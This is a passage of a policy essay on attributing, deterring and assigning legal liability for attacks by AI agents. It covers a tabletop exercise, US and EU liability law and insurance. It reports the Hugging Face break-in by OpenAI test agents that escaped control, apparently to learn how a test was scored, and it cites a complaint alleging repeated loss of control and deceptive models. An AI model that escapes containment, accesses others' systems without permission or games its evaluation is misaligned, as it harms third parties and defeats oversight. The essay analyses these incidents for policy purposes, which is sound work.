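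| A rogue AI agent | Quickly lock down networks to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its close cooperation against a runaway AI agent. If officials blamed China for what the agent had done, they would lose the partner they most needed and might start a war.

Participants also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them to respond more aggressively. This combination is worrying because officials know least about both the culprit and the danger in the first days of a crisis.

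In every session, several participants suggested that the government invest in faster ways to analyse and attribute AI-enabled attacks. They wanted to be able to trace an agent to its origin or owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They thought this might require partnerships with AI companies, which employ most of the experts.

### Measures that suit every culprit

Participants also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested:

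- strengthening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military communications
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- preparing plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

In the second turn they added backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. Some wanted secure communications that did not depend on networks the agents might control. They also favoured setting up a back channel to China before any crisis, to discuss rogue agents. The channel would be useful even if China were a suspect, because China could use it to explain itself or offer evidence.

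Some of these measures could cause regret if the threat turns out to be something else. Strengthening a power station's defences would do little harm, but shutting down a data centre might needlessly interrupt access to a hospital's records. Participants doubted that the government could carry out a selective shutdown, because they did not know which infrastructure was most at risk and would have needed help from many companies, some of them abroad. In two sessions, they worried that fitting shutdown switches to many products would create security and civil rights problems. Measures that can be prepared before an attack, such as backups and manual controls, are therefore better candidates than those that officials would have to improvise.

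### What a tabletop exercise can show

An exercise like this can show which facts people want before they decide and which plans they find they lack. The conflict between the three responses is a useful finding because it depends more on the situation than on who took part. Any government would find it hard to cooperate with China while preparing to fight it.

The exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is or what real leaders would do. RAND chose the scenario and gave participants the correct attribution in the second turn, which real officials might never get. No participants played the Chinese government, so the exercise did not test whether China would cooperate. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials. The others were analysts, and one session included only one official. RAND staff decided from their notes which issues had mattered most, and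 they changed the scenario slightly between runs.

### Deniability and escalation

States that want deniability may give their agents more independence, because operators risk leaving a trace each time they step in to rent a server or restart an agent. An agent that runs alone is also harder to stop if it goes wrong.

States can also obscure their role in attacks by using private firms. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect that contractors, proxies and commercial security companies may be among the first to adopt offensive agents. It could then be hard to tell a state-ordered attack from a company's own experiment. Even if investigators identified the company, lawyers would still have to apply the tests of state control, and a government might decide whether to retaliate before they finished.

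A victim can also identify the right state but misjudge its intent. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* warns that an autonomous operation could spread beyond its target, or that its victim could mistake it for an attack on nuclear command systems. Rival states have rarely let cyber operations escalate seriously, partly because human operators could pause, redirect or abort them. An agent works faster and may fail in less familiar ways, so a crisis could begin before the sponsor had explained itself. The article considers such a crisis unlikely but potentially disastrous. Identifying the agent more reliably would not solve the problem, because the victim would also need to know the agent's instructions.

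Uncertainty does not always make escalation more likely. Baliga and colleagues suggest that retaliation could spread if a state blamed the wrong party, which then struck back. But they add that if the wrongly accused party could not tell who had hit it, it might do nothing, ending the conflict. A government that does not know whom to punish may also wait, which can give investigators time to identify the culprit.

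### The case for relying on defence

Defences can work without anyone knowing who the attacker is. If the power company's breakers had rejected unsafe commands, they would have blocked them whether they came from the militant group, a state, a hijacker, a badly configured maintenance agent or a runaway agent. If repair crews could have restored the power by hand within hours, many of the 60 people might have lived, even if a faulty relay had caused the blackout. The threat of punishment could have deterred only some of these culprits, and only before the event.

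Csernatoni and Pawlak recommend a strategy of this kind for the European Union, which they call asymmetric resilience. The EU would invest in AI-driven defences, spare capacity and rapid recovery rather than try to match American or Chinese offensive power. Attacks would then achieve less, which reduces the attacker's gain in the formula for deterrence, so even an uncertain threat of punishment may be enough to deter an attack.

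The main weakness is that defences are uneven. According to Just Security, regional utilities, health-care providers and volunteers who maintain open-source software already struggle to follow current best practice. New tools can add to their work. The open-source project cURL, for example, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after it received a flood of poor AI-generated reports. The weakest defences matter more than the average because an attacker who can choose the target will look for an easy one, such as the hospital with the oldest equipment.

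Agents also make failed attempts cheaper. Suppose an attack is worth 10 to the attacker and has a 5 percent chance of success, so that each attempt is worth 0.5 on average. An attempt is not worth making if human hackers would cost 1, but it is if an agent would cost 0.1. Fifty independent attempts would have a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Defenders would learn from the failures, so the attempts would not be fully independent, but an attacker who faces no punishment can keep trying.

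It is also uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, then considered how AI might affect each. He found no single answer. One of the broader claims he examined is that successful defence does not discourage attackers. If that is right, good defences may save lives without deterring attackers.

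Defence is therefore a more reliable protection against AI agents than the threat of punishment, because it also covers accidents and agents that escape control, and it still works when investigators can't identify who was responsible. But the threat of punishment is still useful. Most groups capable of killing many people have members, money and sponsors that investigators can find, and without that threat they could try again as often as they liked.

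### What would settle the dispute?

Researchers could test the theory of hidden suspects in a laboratory. Volunteers would play attackers and defenders for real money, while the researchers varied how well the defenders could detect attacks and identify attackers. In some rounds, the researchers would add a computer player that attacked regardless of the consequences, like a runaway agent. If the human attackers attacked more often in those rounds, that would support the prediction that runaway agents shield other culprits.

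RAND plans to vary its exercise, perhaps by letting participants attribute the attack quickly. It would learn more by randomly giving groups a correct attribution, a wrong one or none, without telling them how reliable the attribution was. The results would show how often officials retaliated against the wrong party and whether no-regret measures made them more willing to wait.

Evidence from real attackers would be even more valuable. Messages on seized computers could show whether the attackers expected to get away with the attack and whether using an agent affected that expectation. But these messages come from people who went ahead, so they provide little evidence about people who were deterred.

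Governments could test deterrence by denial when they fund better defences at hundreds of small utilities. They usually cannot upgrade every site at once, so they could choose the order at random and publish it. If attackers made fewer attempts on the upgraded utilities, the defences would be deterring them. If the attempts continued but did less damage, the defences would be protecting people without deterring anyone. If attackers merely moved to utilities still waiting for an upgrade, governments would have a strong reason to finish quickly.

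## Does liability reach those who hide behind an agent?

Governments can retaliate or improve defences, but the families of the 60 people who died in the winter power failure would go to court. A court can punish people or collect money from them only if it can identify and reach them. An operator who used an agent to stay hidden may also live abroad or own nothing worth seizing. The remaining defendants are the companies that trained and hosted the model, which are easy to find.

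### When nobody told the agent to attack

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It prohibits seven kinds of conduct involving unauthorised access to computers and carries civil and criminal penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law*. If militants tell an agent to break into a power company, the CFAA applies to them much as if they had typed the commands themselves, but it is hard to apply when nobody ordered the break-in.

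Most US criminal laws require proof that the accused acted knowingly, which Just Security explains as being aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal. For hacking, the 2022 charging policy in the Justice Department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's staff did not know that its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems while this was happening.

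Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the break-in would make them read like an indictment with a confession attached. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes this as a summary of the case for accountability, but the comparison also shows that prosecutors lack an employee's intent to attribute to the company. A US company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of work and partly for the company's benefit, because the employee's intent counts as the company's, but courts do not recognise intent in software.

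In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest a way round this problem. One part of the CFAA covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. They argue that a company might be reckless if it switched off a model's safeguards, told it to exploit software flaws and left it some connection to the internet. But the provision still requires intentional access, and a company that carelessly lets an agent escape has not intended it to enter anyone's computer.

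They also cite the case of Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program spread across the early internet in 1988 and disabled thousands of computers. Schneier calls the Morris worm another experiment that escaped the lab, and asks how the Hugging Face attack differs from it. The difference is that Morris released the worm on purpose and meant it to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside a test. Morris did not mean to disable the computers, but the appeals court held in 1991 that the law required intent only for the access. Cohen and colleagues also cite a case in which a court allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that had damaged a car, but that comparison is weaker for the same reason, since Porsche intended to send the update.

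Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know its agents might do this. Kajunju thinks that after several incidents, another one would be at least "knowing". This would be a strong argument for recklessness but a weaker one for knowledge, because a company can know that its agents sometimes break into other systems without knowing that one is doing so today.

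Civil claims under the CFAA have the same problem, since the claimant must prove a violation. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, has instead sued OpenAI under California's own hacking law. The complaint, dated 29 September 2026, relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted alone, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit." The nonprofit still has to prove that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed the computers or caused someone else to. AB 316 also refers to harm to the plaintiff, but the victim of the break-in was Hugging Face rather than the nonprofit.

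A federal appeals court has made developers harder to hold liable in another way. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site for customers. The court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed, because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). The ruling would not help OpenAI much over Hugging Face, since OpenAI was running the agents itself. But if an unknown customer used a hosted agent to attack the grid, the host could cite the ruling to argue that only the customer had broken the law.

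### What prosecutors and lawmakers have said

The FBI had announced no investigation of the break-ins by late September, according to the Associated Press's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create models intending to commit a crime. He did not want to punish those who had lawfully built something that a criminal then altered. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. A June 2026 executive order directs the department to prioritize cases in which people use AI to hack. None of this covers a company whose agent hacked somebody against the company's wishes.

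Leonard Bailey, former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under current law. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that Congress may need to act.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). "Should have known" is a low threshold for a crime because it allows a conviction for carelessness alone. Every leading developer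 now knows that its agents can hack, so trials would mostly be about whether the precautions were reasonable.

Hawley's position conflicts with that of much of his party. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that other Republicans at the hearing put more weight on competition with China. The White House had just announced a set of safety commitments by AI executives, which President Trump called "morally binding". Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January, the senators will have to reintroduce it. A new crime would also not apply to attacks committed before it became law.

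After a disaster that killed people, prosecutors could charge a careless company with involuntary manslaughter and would not need a hacking law. They brought this charge against the Californian utility PG&E after its faulty equipment started a fire that killed 85 people in 2018. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts and was fined about $3.5 million, but nobody went to prison. Civil claims are therefore likely to be the main threat to a large company.

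### Operators outside a court's reach

Victims can sue an unidentified defendant and use court orders to find out who it is. But if the operator used its own machines and a stranger's account, there may be no one to serve with the orders.

An operator in another country may escape liability even after being identified. US prosecutors charged six Russian officers over Olympic Destroyer and other attacks, but Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. Foreign governments are also generally immune from civil claims for such harm in US courts unless the whole wrong took place in the United States. In 2017 a US appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by a Maryland man who said Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because the operators had been abroad. An agent running on a foreign server could raise the same difficulty.

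Congress has made an exception for deaths from terrorism sponsored by states on an official list, such as Iran. American families have won judgments worth billions of dollars against Iran, but it does not pay willingly, and they have collected only part of the money, mostly from seized assets and a special US fund. Most militant groups have even less that a court can seize.

### What the families would have to prove

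The families might therefore sue the company behind the model. They could use three main kinds of claim:

| Claim | What the families must prove | Main difficulty if someone else ran the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care, and this caused the deaths | The operator's crime may break the chain of causation |
| Product liability | The model was a product with a defect, and the defect caused the deaths | A model that follows a criminal's instructions may not be defective |
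| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity was abnormally dangerous, and that danger caused the deaths | Courts may not put training or hosting a model in this category |

In a negligence case, the families would need to show what a careful company would have done, such as checking the customer's identity or blocking commands to industrial equipment. The company would answer that a militant group had cut the power. Courts often treat a stranger's deliberate crime as the legal cause of the harm, unless that crime was the very danger the defendant should have guarded against. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely because the group used their ordinary services. That case concerned a terrorism law rather than negligence, but a model host would cite it.

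Product liability requires a defect, but it does not depend on carelessness in the way negligence does. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, though a federal judge in Florida let a product claim against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed in 2025. Claimants now often combine several legal theories. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state's lawsuit over ChatGPT includes negligence, strict liability and public nuisance claims.

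Strict liability for dangerous activities, such as blasting and keeping wild animals, traditionally requires neither carelessness nor a defect. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security executive quoted by the Associated Press, compares an AI company to a tiger owner who is responsible because the cage had no lock. The usual rule for tigers is stricter, since the owner has to pay for injuries even if the cage was locked. Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Without a new law, the families would have to persuade a court that the activity was uncommon and that it was highly dangerous even with reasonable care. It would be hard to show that hosting a chatbot is uncommon, since more than a billion people use AI, but easier to show this for a test in which thousands of agents practise hacking.

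All three claims normally require the families to show which company's model was involved, though courts have occasionally relaxed such requirements. In 1980 California's highest court let women sue several makers of a harmful drug, DES, without showing which one had made the pills their mothers took. Each maker could owe damages in proportion to its share of the market. That worked because the pills were practically identical. AI models differ in their safeguards, so the same rule could make a careful host pay for harm caused by a careless host's model.

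### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack.

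The complaint rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It gives several reasons:

- OpenAI knew its models were skilled at hacking, behaved unpredictably and could be deceptive.
- It deliberately left out or removed safeguards while testing them.
- The testing environment was flawed, and nobody was supervising it properly.
- In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

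The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The difference supports the claim that OpenAI misled the public. It supports the foreseeability argument less, because only incidents that OpenAI knew about before July could have warned it.

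The early signs are better evidence. If OpenAI carried on after learning that agents had escaped, it can hardly argue that an escape was unimaginable. It could still argue that nobody would have expected them to attack another company to learn how a test was scored. That argument may not help much, because courts usually require a defendant to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen.

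OpenAI answered that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general. But the attorney general alleges that OpenAI met subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI can fairly complain about being sued when other labs have had the same problem, but that is a weak legal defence, since a whole industry can be careless.

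California wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works, return money it improperly obtained, and surrender any profits from the practices. It also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement to a customer separately. Still, an order about how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the penalties.

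The case is at its first stage, with no reported ruling as of early December 2026, and the allegations are unproven. A victory would show that a state can hold a developer to account for running its own agents badly, but not that courts can reach an operator in hiding, because this defendant is known, solvent and based in California.

Hugging Face has chosen not to sue, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting. Victims may have good reasons not to sue, such as the cost or a business relationship, but no one is held liable under private law unless a victim sues.

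### The new European rules

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. The revised directive counts software, including AI, as a product, while American courts are still arguing about whether it is one. A maker has to pay for death, injury and some other losses if a defect in its product caused them, whether or not it was careless. If the maker is outside the EU, a victim can claim from the importer or the maker's representative in the EU.

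Because companies hold most of the evidence, the directive also allows a claimant who presents a plausible case to ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not comply, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

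If the product was defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving the case after disclosure, especially because the technology is complex, showing that a defect or a causal link is likely may be enough for the court to presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

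If the power failure happened in the EU and involved a commercial agent, the families could ask for the host's logs, and the host could not safely delete or withhold them. A hacker's involvement would not reduce the company's liability if a defect had also contributed to the harm. This could help the families a lot if a hijacker had exploited a weakness in the maintenance firm's agent. It would help less if militants had rented a model that worked as designed, because the families would still have to show that following such orders was a defect.

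The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a group used such a model, the families would have no maker to sue unless a company had built the model into a commercial product.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue for carelessness, even when the defendant had operated the product but not made it. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims who sue a careless operator must therefore rely mostly on ordinary national rules, which may require proof that the carelessness led the agent to act as it did.

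### A firm that can pay only a tenth

Winning in court does not fully compensate victims if the defendant cannot pay. A company worth $5 billion that causes $50 billion of harm loses $5 billion and goes bankrupt, and the victims or the public bear the remaining $45 billion.

The gap also makes the company less careful beforehand. Suppose its agents have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing the $50 billion disaster. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $5 million. A $20 million precaution that removes the danger would be well worth it for society, but a company that counted only its own money would not pay for it. Making liability stricter does not change this, because the company would already lose everything in the disaster.

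Even when a large company is liable, its victims may not be paid in full. California can hold a utility liable, without proof of fault, for fires its equipment starts. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, expecting claims of as much as $30 billion from several years of fires. A trust has since paid victims roughly 70 percent of the value of the claims it approved.

The largest AI developers are worth far more than $5 billion, so they could pay for a bigger disaster. But their value depends on investors' confidence, which might disappear the day after someone uses their model in an attack. A small firm that adapts an open-weight model and sells it could cause nearly as much harm and have almost no assets to pay for it.

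### What insurers now exclude

Insurance could fill some of the gap, but insurers have been narrowing what they cover. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued clauses for policies from January 2026 that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. Some are broad enough to exclude physical injuries. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" exclusion of AI for several kinds of policy, including those that protect directors. Insurers don't have to use these clauses, so a company may still find cover, perhaps at a higher price.

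Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its members to exclude some state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies, including at least those that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The policies must also set out how the parties will decide whether a state was responsible. So the insurer might not have to pay for the power failure if a state-backed attack caused it, but might have to if the maintenance firm's agent malfunctioned.

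This gives insurers a financial reason to favour one attribution. They usually have to prove that an exclusion applies, so uncertain evidence favours the policyholder. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, which the United States and Britain attributed to Russia, insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion, citing a war exclusion. An American appeals court rejected their argument in 2023 because the exclusion did not clearly cover a cyberattack on a company uninvolved in the war. Insurers have since rewritten the exclusion.

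### Ways to pay for the rest

Governments could make insurance compulsory for anyone who develops or runs powerful agents, as they do for drivers. Insurers would check a company's precautions and charge more if they were poor. But companies can buy only as much cover as insurers will sell. If the $5 billion company had to buy $2 billion of cover, it and its insurer could pay $7 billion, or 14 percent of a $50 billion loss. Insurers also have no past disasters to help them set a fair price, and a hidden operator would not buy a policy.

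Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes making companies pay for disasters that nearly happened. If an agent does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, a court would add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. In the example above, the company escapes liability for $45 million of expected harm a year. If the chance of a near miss that leads to a lawsuit is 10 percent a year, a $450 million penalty would restore the missing incentive, because the expected penalty would be $45 million a year. The company could afford this penalty and would have to pay it before anyone died.

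Heavy penalties for near misses are the best answer to the problem of bankruptcy, but they face three obstacles. First, a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and an estimate ten times too high would make the penalty ten times too large. Second, the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss, and a near miss may cause little loss. Lawmakers could avoid that limit by setting fines instead. Third, someone has to learn of the near miss and bring a case. State AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require reports only of very serious incidents, according to *Media Monitor*. OpenAI did not disclose attacks by its agents on a German wiki and on RubyGems, a coding platform, until outside researchers found them. Heavy penalties would give companies another reason to hide near misses, unless the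 penalty for hiding one was even heavier.

Nuclear power offers a model for pooled insurance. Each American nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which gives them a reason to watch each other's safety. Together, the insurance and contributions provide roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that level.

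If ten AI developers each promised $3 billion, their pool could cover $30 billion of the $50 billion loss. It could also pay the families when nobody knew which member's model the attackers had used, which would remove one of the main obstacles to suing a developer. But the United States has fewer than a hundred reactors, all licensed and in known places, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model. The pool would have to either pay for attacks that used non-members' models or refuse victims who could not show that a member's model was involved. A cap on liability would also bring back part of the original problem.

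No-fault compensation is the surest way to help victims. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress set up a fund that paid about $7 billion to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 people who were injured. Claimants did not have to prove who was at fault, but in exchange for payment they gave up the right to sue the airlines. The EU's new directive likewise allows countries to set up schemes, preferably without using public money, for victims who cannot get compensation because no one is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

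A fund needs carefully written conditions. The US government's programme for sharing insurers' losses from terrorism covers only acts by "an individual or individuals" who want to coerce the public or influence the government. A runaway agent is not an individual, so the programme might not apply if one caused a blackout. A fund for AI disasters could avoid this problem by covering mass harm from cyberattacks and infrastructure failures, whatever the cause. The fund would give developers a reason to be careful only if they financed it and riskier developers paid more.

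### Does making developers pay deter hidden operators?

A militant who expects never to be found has no reason to care that OpenAI or Anthropic might have to pay for an attack. Developer liability can affect such people only indirectly, by giving companies a reason to check customers' identities, watch for attacks and refuse dangerous requests. Similarly, banks screen customers for money laundering because regulators can fine the banks even when the launderers escape. These measures are a form of deterrence by denial, and they work only to the extent that the attacker depends on the company.

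That dependence is limited. Consider a hypothetical 100 would-be attackers, of whom 70 prefer hosted models and 30 run their own. If liability leads hosts to stop 35 of the 70, and 25 of those then download an open-weight model, liability has prevented only 10 of the 100 from using an agent. The number of accounts a host closes is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks it prevents. The 25 who switch may also be harder to trace, but they may have a weaker model, and some will fail because of it.

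The main objection is that such liability punishes whoever can be reached, rather than whoever is guilty. If a skilled state agency deceives a host that screened its customers well, the host has done nothing wrong, and making it pay would not make the state more careful. Honest customers would also face higher prices and more refusals, like the refusals Hugging Face met while investigating its own break-in.

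The objection is convincing against punishment but less so against compensation. A criminal conviction or punitive damages should depend on what the company did wrong. Ordinary damages also determine who bears a loss, and it is not obviously fairer to leave the loss with 60 bereaved families than with a company that profits from the model. The company can also do more than the families to reduce the risk. That argument is no longer convincing when the company cannot control how its model is used. The developer of an open-weight model can test it and decide not to publish it, but after release the developer cannot close an account or recall the copies.

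The objection doesn't apply when the developer is also the operator. In the Hugging Face case, the company the law could reach had set up the test and could have stopped it. Liability is most likely to improve safety in such cases, and when identifiable firms deploy agents carelessly. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still sees essential gaps in liability, especially for developers.

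When an operator stays hidden, a reasonable rule would make the host pay damages if it had ignored warning signs or failed to keep records that would have identified its customer. If the host had taken good precautions and handed over its logs, an industry fund would compensate the victims instead. This would give hosts a reason to help investigators. If they had to pay for every attack traced to their model, they would be better off keeping no logs.

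### What evidence would help?

Researchers could measure how many attackers switch models. Hosts that plan stricter identity checks could introduce them country by country, in a random order. If attacks by agents fell in the countries with checks and did not rise elsewhere or shift to open-weight models, pressure on hosts would be keeping some attackers from using agents. If the same groups soon reappeared with other models, the checks would mostly be causing attackers to switch. The comparison would require investigators to identify the model used in enough attacks, which they often cannot do.

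Researchers could use the new European rules to study whether liability changes what developers do. They could compare how much the same companies spend on testing, how many dangerous requests they block and how long they keep logs, before and after the rules apply. This comparison would be weaker evidence than a random order, because companies sell much the same models everywhere and many other things are changing.

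Insurance prices might eventually also help show which precautions reduce risk. If an insurer charged a developer much less after the developer improved its monitoring, and later claims justified the discount, the better monitoring probably reduced the risk. Rare disasters may never produce enough claims to check this. Near misses are more common, so a confidential register of them, open to insurers and researchers, would be more useful than waiting for a catastrophe.
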